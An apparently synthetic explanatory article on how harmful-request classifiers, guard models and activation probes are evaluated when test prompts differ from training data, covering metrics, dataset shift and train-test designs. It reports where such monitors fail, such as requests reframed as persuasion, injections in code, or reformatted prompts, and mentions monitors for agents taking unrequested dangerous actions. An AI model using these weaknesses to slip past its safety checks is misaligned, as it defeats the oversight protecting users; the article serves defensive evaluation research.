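# How harmful-request classifiers are evaluated when prompts differ from their training data

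## Harmful-request classifiers and the scores they are given

A harmful-request classifier gives a user's request to an AI system a harm score and flags the request when the score passes a set threshold. Developers build the classifier from a source dataset, a collection of prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful or benign, and then use it on prompts from elsewhere. A classifier trained on short, blunt commands in English may have to score long role-play stories, questions in another language, or prompts whose labellers defined harm differently. A prompt distribution shift is any such difference in which prompts occur, how they are labelled, or how common harmful ones are. Researchers measure its effect by scoring the classifier on a target dataset, a collection of labelled prompts from a different origin than the source dataset.

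Harmful-request classifiers are one of several layers of protection. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, distinguishes input guards, which read the user's prompt, from output guards, which read the main model's answer. Harmful-request classifiers are input guards. Blocking a prompt at this stage saves the cost of running the main model, and the check can often run in parallel with that model so that the user does not have to wait for it. Output guards are still needed because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that external guards leave the main model unchanged, whereas training a model to refuse alters it.

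### Four ways to turn a prompt into a score

Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Widely used examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. NVIDIA's recent *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* is a fine-tuned version of the general-purpose model Gemma-3-4B. These models receive the prompt in a template, often with a list of forbidden categories, and generate a label one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An evaluator who can see the next-token probabilities can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score; otherwise, the evaluator has only the label. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, consider text generation an inefficient way to classify. Their much smaller guard reads the prompt and the candidate labels in a single pass and gives each label a probability.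 It chooses the more probable of "safe" and "unsafe", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, although a separate prediction of the harm category can still change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe".

A probe is a small classifier trained on the main model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt, so it needs no second language model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the 4,096 activations that the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces at the final token of the user's message. The score is 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), where *h* is the activations, *w* is the learned weights and *b* is a constant, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Because the probe uses computation that the main model does anyway, it can flag a request before an AI agent acts on it, as David and Fomin (2026) point out in *Prompted to Discriminate*. Probes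 require access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models do not have.

The third kind, the prompted judge, is a general-purpose language model without special training for the task. An evaluator writes an instruction asking whether the request is harmful and reads the reply. The wording of the instruction strongly affects the results. Fomin gave one Llama model four different instructions for spotting prompt injections, which are malicious commands hidden in emails or other material an AI system processes. With one instruction, the judge flagged 11% of the attacks and 1.4% of the benign prompts. With another, it flagged 93% of the attacks and 18.9% of the benign prompts. Each instruction produces one fixed verdict per prompt instead of a score, so the evaluator has no threshold to adjust.

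Text-only classifiers use only counts of words or characters. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used naive Bayes, which records how often each word or short run of words occurs in the harmful and in the benign training prompts, then combines the resulting odds to score a new prompt. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, on single words and punctuation marks. These classifiers serve mainly as a baseline. They don't represent what a sentence means, so when they match a method that uses more computation, that method's score is weak evidence that it detects meaning. They can match such methods surprisingly well on familiar material. When Wang and colleagues tested naive Bayes on prompts from the datasets it had trained on, its accuracy ranged from 84%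 to 100% and was above 95% for most combinations of datasets.

### The prompts behind the scores

Studies often reuse the same public datasets, several of which are single-class, meaning that they contain only harmful prompts or only benign ones.

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and has about 500 direct instructions to do something harmful. The researchers wrote fifty by hand and had an uncensored language model produce more like them. People wrote the prompts for *HarmBench* (2024), guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Of its 400 text prompts, 200 are self-contained requests modelled on earlier sets such as AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 100 come with a passage of context. A test set built from HarmBench may include only some of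 these prompts. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) kept 103 of the 400, dropping copyright, cybercrime, illegal activity and misinformation as outside its definition of safety.

Dolly, Alpaca and OpenOrca are collections of everyday instructions for training chat models, and researchers treat them as wholly benign. A typical Dolly prompt asks how hardwood differs from softwood, which few classifiers would mistake for a harmful request.

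The remaining sets mix harmful and harmless prompts in very different proportions. WildJailbreak contains some harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role-play and similar devices to get round a model's refusals. In the version that Fomin used, 90.5% of the 2,210 prompts are harmful. WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute, has a training part and a test part called WildGuardTest, whose roughly 1,725 items are partly synthetic and partly written by people. The OpenAI Moderation dataset is labelled according to a written content policy. ToxicChat contains prompts that real users typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. Human labellers found only about 7% of them toxic.

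XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, all hand-written. The safe prompts contain words that usually signal danger, and "How to kill a Python process" is the standard example of such a near-miss benign prompt. OR-Bench (over-refusal benchmark) applies the same idea on a larger scale. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, use only the safe prompts from XSTest, so their test set has a single class.

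Single-class datasets are common. Of the 17 datasets on which Fomin reports results, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Most measures in use need both classes, so evaluators have to get the missing class from another source. David and Fomin, for instance, rank every dataset's harmful prompts against one shared pool of benign ones.

### From scores to metrics

An example with six prompts is enough to define the usual measures. Suppose a classifier gives three harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three benign prompts scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags every prompt that scores 0.5 or higher, which here means the harmful prompts at 0.9 and 0.6 and the benign prompt at 0.5.

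The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 2/3. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 1/3; some evaluators report specificity instead, which is one minus that rate. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, again 2/3. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

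F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the harmful prompts that the classifier flags, FP the benign prompts that it flags, and FN the harmful prompts that it misses. In the example F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Benign prompts that the classifier correctly leaves alone appear nowhere in the formula. All four measures depend on the threshold:

| Flag at or above | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
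|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

AUROC, which some papers write AUC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.5, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

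A classifier can have an AUROC of 0.89 and still flag nothing. If all six scores are halved, their order stays the same, so AUROC is still 8/9, but no prompt reaches the 0.5 threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar case in practice. When the researchers reworded the requests, each of the monitor's components lost at most 0.03 of AUROC. But of the requests it flagged in plain form, the monitor flagged only 11% when they were reframed as persuasion.

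Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when a classifier misses most malicious prompts, if nearly all the prompts are benign. Zizzo and colleagues' random forest reached an accuracy of 97.9% on datasets it had not trained on. Those datasets held 376 malicious prompts and 10,327 benign ones, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 96.5%. The forest's recall was only 39.6%, although its AUROC was 0.951. The comparison has no AUROC for Llama Guard 2 and several other systems because they return only a label.

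### What an ordinary comparison reports

Artificial Analysis' comparison is a good example of current practice. The firm tested specialist guard models, a moderation service and two prompted general-purpose models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. It converted every answer into "safe" or "unsafe", computed F1 on each dataset and averaged the three scores with equal weight so that ToxicChat would not dominate because of its size. The firm worked in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested, and describes its analysis as independent.

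Evaluators often use average F1 as the main score. The leaderboard of GuardBench, a collection of 40 safety datasets, ranks guard models by it. In October 2025, the top-ranked model overall, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, scored slightly lower than its predecessor on English prompts (90.1 against 90.4). Other evaluators vary the measure by dataset. The documentation page *Nemotron Content Safety* gives F1 for OpenAI Moderation and a false positive rate for XSTest, which suits a dataset designed to provoke false alarms.

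A single average F1 does not show whether a classifier tends to miss unsafe prompts or block safe ones. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, a classifier would have an F1 of 0.80 if it caught every unsafe prompt but blocked 100 safe ones, or if it blocked no safe prompts but missed 67 unsafe ones. Operators of a children's service and a fiction-writing tool would not regard these results as equally good, and Artificial Analysis publishes recall and specificity separately for this reason.

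F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the dataset. A classifier that flags 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones gets an F1 of 0.89 on XSTest. With the same rates, it gets about 0.56 on ToxicChat, where only 7% of prompts are toxic and false alarms outnumber correct flags. The average of the two scores doesn't describe the classifier's performance on either dataset.

Scores also depend on choices that evaluators make before any averaging. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose status depends on the policy in force. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, which raised the model's recall from 47% to 84% and lowered its precision from 89% to 69%. This moved the model from tenth to first among the 14 that they ranked by recall. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety had the highest F1, by less than half a point.

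The average also doesn't distinguish familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on the training part of WildGuardMix, then tested it on benchmarks that included WildGuardTest. For a model trained this way, a WildGuardTest score mostly measures performance on prompts like those in its training data, which a ToxicChat score would not. Because guard models are trained on different data, the same column in a shared table of results can measure transfer to unfamiliar prompts for one model and mostly performance on familiar ones for another.

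To judge from a published figure how a classifier will do on prompts unlike its training data, a reader needs to know which source and target datasets the evaluators paired, which score they computed on each pair, and at what threshold if the score needs one. The reader also needs to know whether the ranking of methods holds from one pair to the next or only on average, and how much the figure would change with a different sample of prompts, another training run or other datasets.

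## How two prompt datasets can differ

A labelled prompt dataset is a sample from a wider population of prompts and labels. Write *x* for a prompt and *y* for its label, with *y* = 1 for harmful and *y* = 0 for benign. The source dataset comes from a joint distribution P_S(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of drawing prompt *x* with label *y*. The target dataset comes from P_T(*x*, *y*). In these terms, prompt distribution shift is any difference between P_S and P_T. A joint distribution can be split into factors in two ways:

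P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

P(*x*) describes which prompts occur and how often. P(*y* | *x*) is the labelling rule, the probability that labellers give prompt *x* the label *y*. P(*y*) gives the shares of harmful and benign prompts, and P(*x* | *y*) describes which prompts occur within each label and how often.

### Which differences a better classifier could overcome

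The prompts can change while the labelling rule stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose the source contains the request "Write a phishing email that imitates a bank", and the target contains a request for a film scene in which a character reads such an email aloud in full. The same labellers would call both prompts harmful. A better classifier could in principle label every prompt in both datasets correctly, because a prompt's correct label doesn't depend on which dataset it is in. This is difficult in practice because the classifier has to learn from blunt requests how to recognise harmful requests for film scenes too.

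The labelling rule can also change while the prompts stay the same (concept shift). *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a "List of perverse words to call someone". The prompt is safe under the policy of Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA safety dataset, but unsafe once the harassment category also forbids lists of insults. A classifier can be right under both rules only if it is given the rule as well as the prompt. A classifier given only the prompt will be wrong about every disputed prompt under one rule or the other, so if the rules disagree about a share *d* of the prompts, its error rates under the two rules add up to at least *d*.

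Finally, the share of harmful prompts can change while the harmful prompts and the benign prompts each look the same as before (label shift). The phishing request might be one of 500 harmful prompts in a test set of 1,000, and one of 10 among 1,000 prompts at a live service. The true positive rate, the false positive rate and AUROC stay the same on average, although precision falls. What changes is how strongly a given prompt should count as evidence of harm. By Bayes' rule,

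P(1 | *x*) / P(0 | *x*) = [P(*x* | 1) / P(*x* | 0)] × [P(1) / P(0)]

Suppose a borderline question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is four times as common among prompts labelled harmful as among those labelled benign. In a balanced dataset, the odds that labellers call it harmful are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In a dataset with 7% harmful prompts, like ToxicChat, the odds are 4 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.30, a probability of 23%. An operator who knows the new share can correct for this by rescaling the scores or moving the threshold, without retraining the classifier. The three changes are therefore not fully separate, because a new harmful share also changes P(*y* | *x*) for borderline prompts.

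Many published pairs of datasets differ in all three ways. WildGuardMix prompts are partly synthetic, while ToxicChat prompts come from real users. ToxicChat also defines harm differently and has a much lower share of harmful prompts. If a classifier trained on WildGuardMix scores lower when tested on ToxicChat, the drop does not show which difference caused it, so researchers have to change one thing at a time to find out.

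### New topics, new formats and new benign prompts

Differences in topic are the easiest to count. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained language models to refuse harmful requests and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort every training and test prompt into harm categories. The test prompts came from AdvBench and two similar benchmarks, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together accounted for 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts. After standard safety training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the test prompts in those scarce categories and to 16.5% of the rest. The study tested models that answer requests, not classifiers that flag them, but its results show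 how a change in the mix of topics can change an average even if performance on each topic stays the same.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, tests topic and format separately. Shire and Kim trained three detectors: a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, each fine-tuned five times with different random seeds. All three had an F1 above 0.96 on test prompts from the same sources as the training data.

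For the change of topic, which they call domain shift, the researchers collected 250 benign texts and 250 injections in each of four fields. The results for two of the detectors, at a threshold of 0.5, differ sharply by field:

| Field | DistilBERT: attacks flagged | DistilBERT: benign flagged | Word counts: attacks flagged | Word counts: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
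| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed most attacks in code and blocked a quarter of the benign legal texts. Its F1 over all four fields was 0.889, which does not show either problem. The legal figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across the five training runs. It may also reflect the texts' style as much as their subject, because the benign legal texts all come from one collection of European Court of Human Rights material.

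To test a change of format, or structural shift, Shire and Kim took 333 benign prompts and 333 injections and altered each in three ways, by wrapping it in JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data), padding it with surrounding text, or adding a prefix that resembled a system prompt. This time almost all the errors were on benign prompts. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of the benign prompts in JSON, 79.6% of those with padding and 91.8% of those with the prefix. The 333 benign prompts came from a set of difficult ones about security and system prompts, so the right baseline is the 38% of that whole set that DeBERTa flagged before any change of format, rather than the 1.2% it flagged of ordinary benign prompts. The new formats roughly doubled that 38% rate, which was already high.

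Evaluators should not assume that these rates hold for harmful-request classifiers. Text that looks like a system prompt is some evidence of an injection, and the prefix may even have changed the correct label of a few prompts, but putting JSON brackets around a request doesn't change whether it is harmful. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety model that Shire and Kim also tested, was much less affected by format. It flagged 18.0% of the difficult benign prompts and 22.2% of the reformatted ones. The method still applies, because topic and format can cause different errors, and an evaluator can see this only by changing them separately and reporting the true and false positive rates for each.

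Benign prompts can differ between datasets just as attacks can. Shire and Kim took 872 difficult benign prompts from public collections and wrote another 600 to fixed guidelines. DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the written ones. After they added 419 benign prompts similar to the written ones to the training data, it flagged only 0.1% of the written prompts but still flagged 31.0% of the public ones, even though both sets contained only benign prompts about security. A low false positive rate on hand-written near-miss benign prompts, such as those in XSTest, may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on near misses that real users type.

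### Different rules for the same prompt

Labels with the same name can mean different things. Kumar and colleagues found an extreme case in two popular collections of paired answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Both mark one answer in each pair as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In PKU-SafeRLHF the chosen answer is the safer of the two, but GPT-4o-mini still judged 82.2% of chosen answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF "rejected" means less helpful, and 87.2% of rejected answers were safe, many of them presumably refusals. Of 92,840 pairs, only 11.8% combined a safe chosen answer with an unsafe rejected one. These labels apply to answers, not prompts, but anyone who pools prompt datasets with a "harmful" column runs the same risk of mixing labels with different meanings.

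A classifier that applies the source dataset's labelling rule perfectly can still score poorly on a target dataset labelled under a different rule. For example, a target dataset might have 1,000 prompts, 70 of them labelled harmful. If the source's rule counts those 70 and another 60 as harmful, the classifier flags 130 prompts. Measured against the target's labels, its recall is 100%, its precision is 70/130, or 54%, and its F1 is 0.70. More training on the source data would not improve these scores, because the classifier already follows the source's rule without error.

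For many probes, this is unavoidable. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on WildGuardMix, which has about 86,800 labelled training examples. They averaged the activations over all of a prompt's tokens. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum, like Fomin's, and the more elaborate ones add terms for interactions between activations, which let them fit the labels more closely. None of the probes takes a policy as input, so their only definition of harm is the one implicit in the WildGuardMix labels. A more flexible probe may just reproduce that definition more faithfully.

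Operators of many guard models can replace the list of forbidden categories in the template without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models then follow the new list. They compared five guard models with general-purpose models from the families the guards were built on, and gave every model each test set's own policy. For the familiar policy, they used hazard categories such as violence, hate and privacy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, with test prompts from Aegis 2.0. The unfamiliar policy came from FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 test prompts from financial services with eight categories, including confidential disclosure and financial misconduct. The MLCommons categories only roughly match what some of the models were trained on. For example, ShieldGemma's developers trained it on only four types of harm, and Granite Guardian's used IBM's own list of risks.

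These are the F1 scores for the decision between safe and unsafe:

| Guard model | Guard, familiar policy | Guard, unfamiliar policy | Base model, familiar policy | Base model, unfamiliar policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
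| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The paper's introduction reports a drop of more than 24 points in F1, but the largest drop in the table is 19 points, for ShieldGemma 2B. Drops of 24 points or more occur only in a harder task, naming the category that a prompt violates. On that task, Llama Guard 3 1B scored 0.49 on AILuminate, a second test set with the MLCommons categories, and 0.22 on FinancialRisk.

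Comparing each guard with its base model gives better evidence than the drops do, because both models are tested on the same prompts. Aegis and FinancialRisk differ in their share of unsafe prompts, which affects F1, as well as in their policies. On FinancialRisk, four of the five guards scored below their base models. The exception, Llama Guard 3 1B, had a weak base model, which caught 98% of the unsafe prompts but with a precision of only 38%. ShieldGemma 2B made no false alarms on FinancialRisk, at least to two decimal places, but missed 52% of the violations, compared with 28% for its base model. The misses were concentrated in the categories furthest from the familiar policy. Averaged over seven models, including two that the researchers trained themselves, the miss rate was 57% for "financial services impartiality" and 17% for personal data, which the MLCommons categories also cover.

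Guards and base models differ in more than their exposure to one policy, so Liu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small general-purpose models on Aegis in the usual way. Gemma 2 2B's score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 on Aegis and fell from 0.81 to 0.75 on FinancialRisk. Llama 3.2 1B, which had flagged almost everything before fine-tuning, improved on both. When the models had to name the violated category, their F1 reached 0.80 on Aegis but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 or less on FinancialRisk. They had learned the Aegis categories and made little use of the new list they were given.

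As a remedy, the researchers propose varying the policy during training. For each of the 24,096 training prompts, they added a copy with an altered policy. In some copies they deleted between one and five categories and renumbered the rest. In others they had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite or add a category so that a safe prompt became unsafe. For example, "Do you think it would be fine for humans to eat any animal?" became unsafe under a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. Because the same prompt now appeared with different labels, the model could no longer predict the label from the prompt alone. Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.83 on FinancialRisk after this training, against 0.71 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.67 when the researchers duplicated the ordinary data. Gemma improved less, from 0.75 to 0.80, which only returned it to about its score before any fine-tuning.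 On Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts under a partly familiar policy, Gemma caught fewer violations than with ordinary fine-tuning (57% against 64%).

A wrong answer under an unfamiliar policy is an error for the operator, since a bank that wants to stop leaks of confidential information gains nothing from a guard that correctly applies another company's rules. Whether it also shows a weakness in the classifier depends on whether the classifier had access to the policy. The guards in this study did, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.81 with the same policy, so the text evidently contained enough information to do much better than Llama Guard's 0.65. The guards' misses therefore count as errors in both senses. The case is less clear for a probe trained on WildGuardMix. If it flags a ToxicChat prompt that the labellers there considered harmless, the flag may be wrong under the WildGuardMix rule too,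 or it may be correct under that rule because the two sets of labellers would judge the prompt differently.

An evaluator cannot tell from the target dataset's labels alone whether a disagreement comes from a difference in policy or a classifier mistake. To find out, the evaluator can have people relabel the disputed prompts under the source dataset's policy. Disagreements that disappear after relabelling come from the policy difference, and those that remain are mistakes. Both numbers are worth reporting because more or better training examples can reduce the mistakes, while a policy difference calls for new labels or a classifier that takes the policy as input.

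### Measuring the difference

One way to measure how much two datasets differ is to train a second classifier to tell which of them a prompt came from. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference between them. If it is nearly always right, the datasets differ systematically, but its accuracy alone does not show how.

Fomin tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from, using a collection of attack and benign datasets. A logistic regression on the last layer's activations identified the right dataset for 89.1% of the prompts. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right for about 14%. The logistic regression's accuracy rose to 96.6% on sparse features from an earlier layer. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. An average of 47 out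 of 131,072 features were active at each token.

Kumar and colleagues used a two-sample test to measure how much each test dataset differed from the training data. They turned every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a logistic regression to distinguish training prompts from test prompts, using equal numbers of each. They then measured its AUROC on held-out prompts. The AUROC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on two random halves of the training data, which should not differ systematically, and got 0.503. This shows that the method does not produce high values when the datasets are alike. A second embedding model gave similar figures.

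A baseline for the classifier's accuracy matters most when the datasets differ in size. Shire and Kim trained a classifier to identify which public collection each of their difficult benign prompts came from, and it was right 79.4% of the time. But 76.1% of the prompts came from one collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, so always guessing that collection would have been almost as accurate. When each source was weighted equally, the classifier's accuracy was 66.8%.

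Two datasets can be easy to tell apart without causing problems for a harmful-request classifier. Suppose every source prompt ends with a full stop and no target prompt does. A classifier trained to identify the dataset would always be right, but a harm classifier that gives no weight to full stops would score as well on the target as on the source. A linear probe's score changes only if the activations differ along a direction to which it gives weight. Fomin measured this overlap by finding the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. These accounted for 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weights, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. The probe therefore relied more than chance would explain on features that identify the datasets, but most of its weight was in other directions.

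In two experiments, how easily a dataset could be told apart from others did not predict how difficult its prompts were for a model. Most prompts in Fomin's collection were easy to trace to their dataset, but a probe trained without Dolly classified 99.6% of Dolly's prompts correctly, while one trained without HarmBench caught only 42.8% of HarmBench's. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, AdvBench was the easiest of the three benchmarks to distinguish from the training data, but after standard safety training, two of the three models gave fewer harmful answers on it than on the other two benchmarks.

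Datasets that are hard to tell apart can also produce very different error rates. The public collections in Shire and Kim's benchmark were only moderately distinguishable, but DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 4.7% of those from Dolly. Fomin recommends the identity classifier as a sanity check when choosing evaluation datasets. It can reveal that a supposedly new test set closely resembles the training data, but evaluators still have to run the harm classifier on the target dataset to measure how well it transfers.

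## Ways to choose training and test datasets

Before running that test, an evaluator has to choose which prompts to train the classifier on and which to keep for testing. Three imaginary datasets, A, B and C, with 1,000 prompts each, are enough to compare the usual designs. A and B come from different research teams, but both consist of blunt harmful requests and everyday questions. C consists of role-play jailbreaks and harmless role-play stories.

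| Design | Train on | Test on | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 80% of all prompts | the other 20% | 1 |
| One source, one target | A | C | 1 |
| Full matrix | A, B and C in turn | each of the other two | 3 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | two of the three | the third | 3 |
| Leave-one-category-out | C, then A and B | A and B, then C | 2 |
| Hand-picked shifts | A and B | C, plus test sets built for expected changes | 1 |

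The designs are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. The order is inexact because a classifier in the full matrix is trained on only one dataset, so it may have a harder task than one trained on all but one.

### Random splits

In a random split, the evaluator pools collections A, B and C, trains a classifier on 80% of the prompts and tests it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, training a new classifier and testing it on a different fifth of the prompts each time, so every prompt is tested once. The result estimates how well the classifier would do on more prompts from the same three collections in the same proportions, which few operators can expect to receive.

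A random split can also put near-copies of one prompt in both the training and test sets. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector reached 100.0% accuracy on a random tenth held out from its training pool. The researchers had built the prompts from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. When they excluded three attack types from the training data and kept all other settings the same, accuracy fell to 75.5% (± 3.3 points).

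If every prompt in collection A were harmful and every prompt in collection B benign, a classifier could label prompts correctly by recognizing which collection they came from. A random split would not reveal this, even with near-copies removed.

### One source and one target

Training on dataset A and testing on dataset C requires only one classifier and estimates how well it transfers from A to C. The result may not hold for transfer from A to another dataset, B, or even from C to A.

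Sometimes only the harmful test prompts come from new datasets. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset and 13,000 benign prompts from AlpacaEval. The 2,568 harmful test prompts came from three other collections, but the 2,000 benign ones also came from AlpacaEval. The true positive rate therefore measures how well the classifiers transfer to new datasets, but the false positive rate only measures performance on a dataset used in training. A classifier that recognised AlpacaEval's style and flagged everything else would get a perfect score on this test.

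Testing a classifier on its training prompts in a different form can also inflate its score. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) trained a probe on prompts in plain text and tested it on encoded versions of the same prompts. The AUROC of 0.985 could mean that the model still represented harm in encoded text, or that the probe recognised prompts from its training data. The study therefore split the prompts in half at random 200 times, each time training a probe on one half in plain text and testing it on the other half in encoded form. Because halving the training data can lower the score by itself, the study also tested each probe on encoded versions of its own training prompts. The difference between these two scores shows how much the probe gains from having seen the prompts before.

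An evaluator can learn more by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on several others. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on a pool of AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set of prompt injections, and tests on three datasets. The first combines HarmBench's harmful requests with benign Alpaca instructions. The second combines injections with benign prompts chosen to resemble them. The third is a larger set of injections without these similar benign prompts.

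A low score on a single pair can mean that the classifier transfers poorly or that the target is difficult for any classifier. To separate these possibilities, Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, compared each model with two others: the same model before training, and the same model trained directly on the target task. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a user wanted help with causing cyber harm. Then they asked a new question about a different kind of text, namely whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested. The share of the possible improvement that carries over is

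(score after source training − score before training) / (score after target training − score before training)

Martin and Roger found that training on cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on the target task. For example, if a model scored 0.80 before training and 0.90 after direct training, a 75% share would mean a score of 0.875 after training on cyber harm. Less similar training tasks, including chemical harm and the sentiment of film reviews, transferred less to this target. On a second target, detecting hidden side tasks in a model's reasoning, training on film reviews helped surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on the second target, so a model can improve on a new target without getting better at recognizing harm.

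Results were worse when the researchers kept conversations like those in training but changed the question. A model trained to spot cyber harm kept answering yes to conversations about cyberattacks when asked whether the user was French, although it had answered correctly before the training. Models trained on the narrow cyber question also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, which the instructions did not cover. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both faults. The study covers few tasks and one family of models. The researchers also chose the learning rate by the directly trained model's score on the target's test set, which favours that model in the comparison.

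### The full matrix

In a full matrix, the evaluator trains one classifier on each dataset and tests it on every other dataset. For *K* datasets, this gives *K*(*K* − 1) scores, or 272 for 17 datasets. The matrix shows which training datasets transfer to which test datasets, and whether transfer works in both directions. The scores are not independent, because they share training and test datasets.

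A dataset with only one class cannot be used for training by itself. Only six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain both classes, so without borrowing prompts for the missing class, the matrix would have 6 × 16 = 96 pairs instead of 272. The scores may also be lower than a deployed classifier would get, since a developer with several datasets would normally train on all of them.

If the pairs of training and test datasets are too easy, the matrix does not help to distinguish them. *BASIS* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six types of prompt injection and tested each probe on all six. Each dataset combined one attack type with clean prompts. AUROC was 1.000 for every pair, so the researchers compared the probes by log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. When a probe was tested on a type it was not trained on, log-loss was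 typically 0.15 to 0.27, or a typical *p* of about 0.76 to 0.86. A probe trained on a mixture of all the types had a log-loss of 0.03 to 0.04, or a *p* of about 0.96 to 0.97. The single-type probes were less confident, but they already ranked these prompts perfectly, so the experiment could not show where transfer between attack types fails.

### Leave-one-dataset-out

In leave-one-dataset-out, the evaluator trains on B and C and tests on A, then trains on A and C and tests on B, and finally trains on A and B and tests on C. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the score for dataset *i* is

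LODO_*i* = M(*f*₋*ᵢ*, D*ᵢ*)

where *f*₋*ᵢ* is the classifier trained on all the datasets except D*ᵢ*, and M is a measure such as accuracy or AUROC. The design takes *K* classifiers and gives *K* scores. Each score estimates how a classifier trained on the pool would do on one particular dataset that it had not seen.

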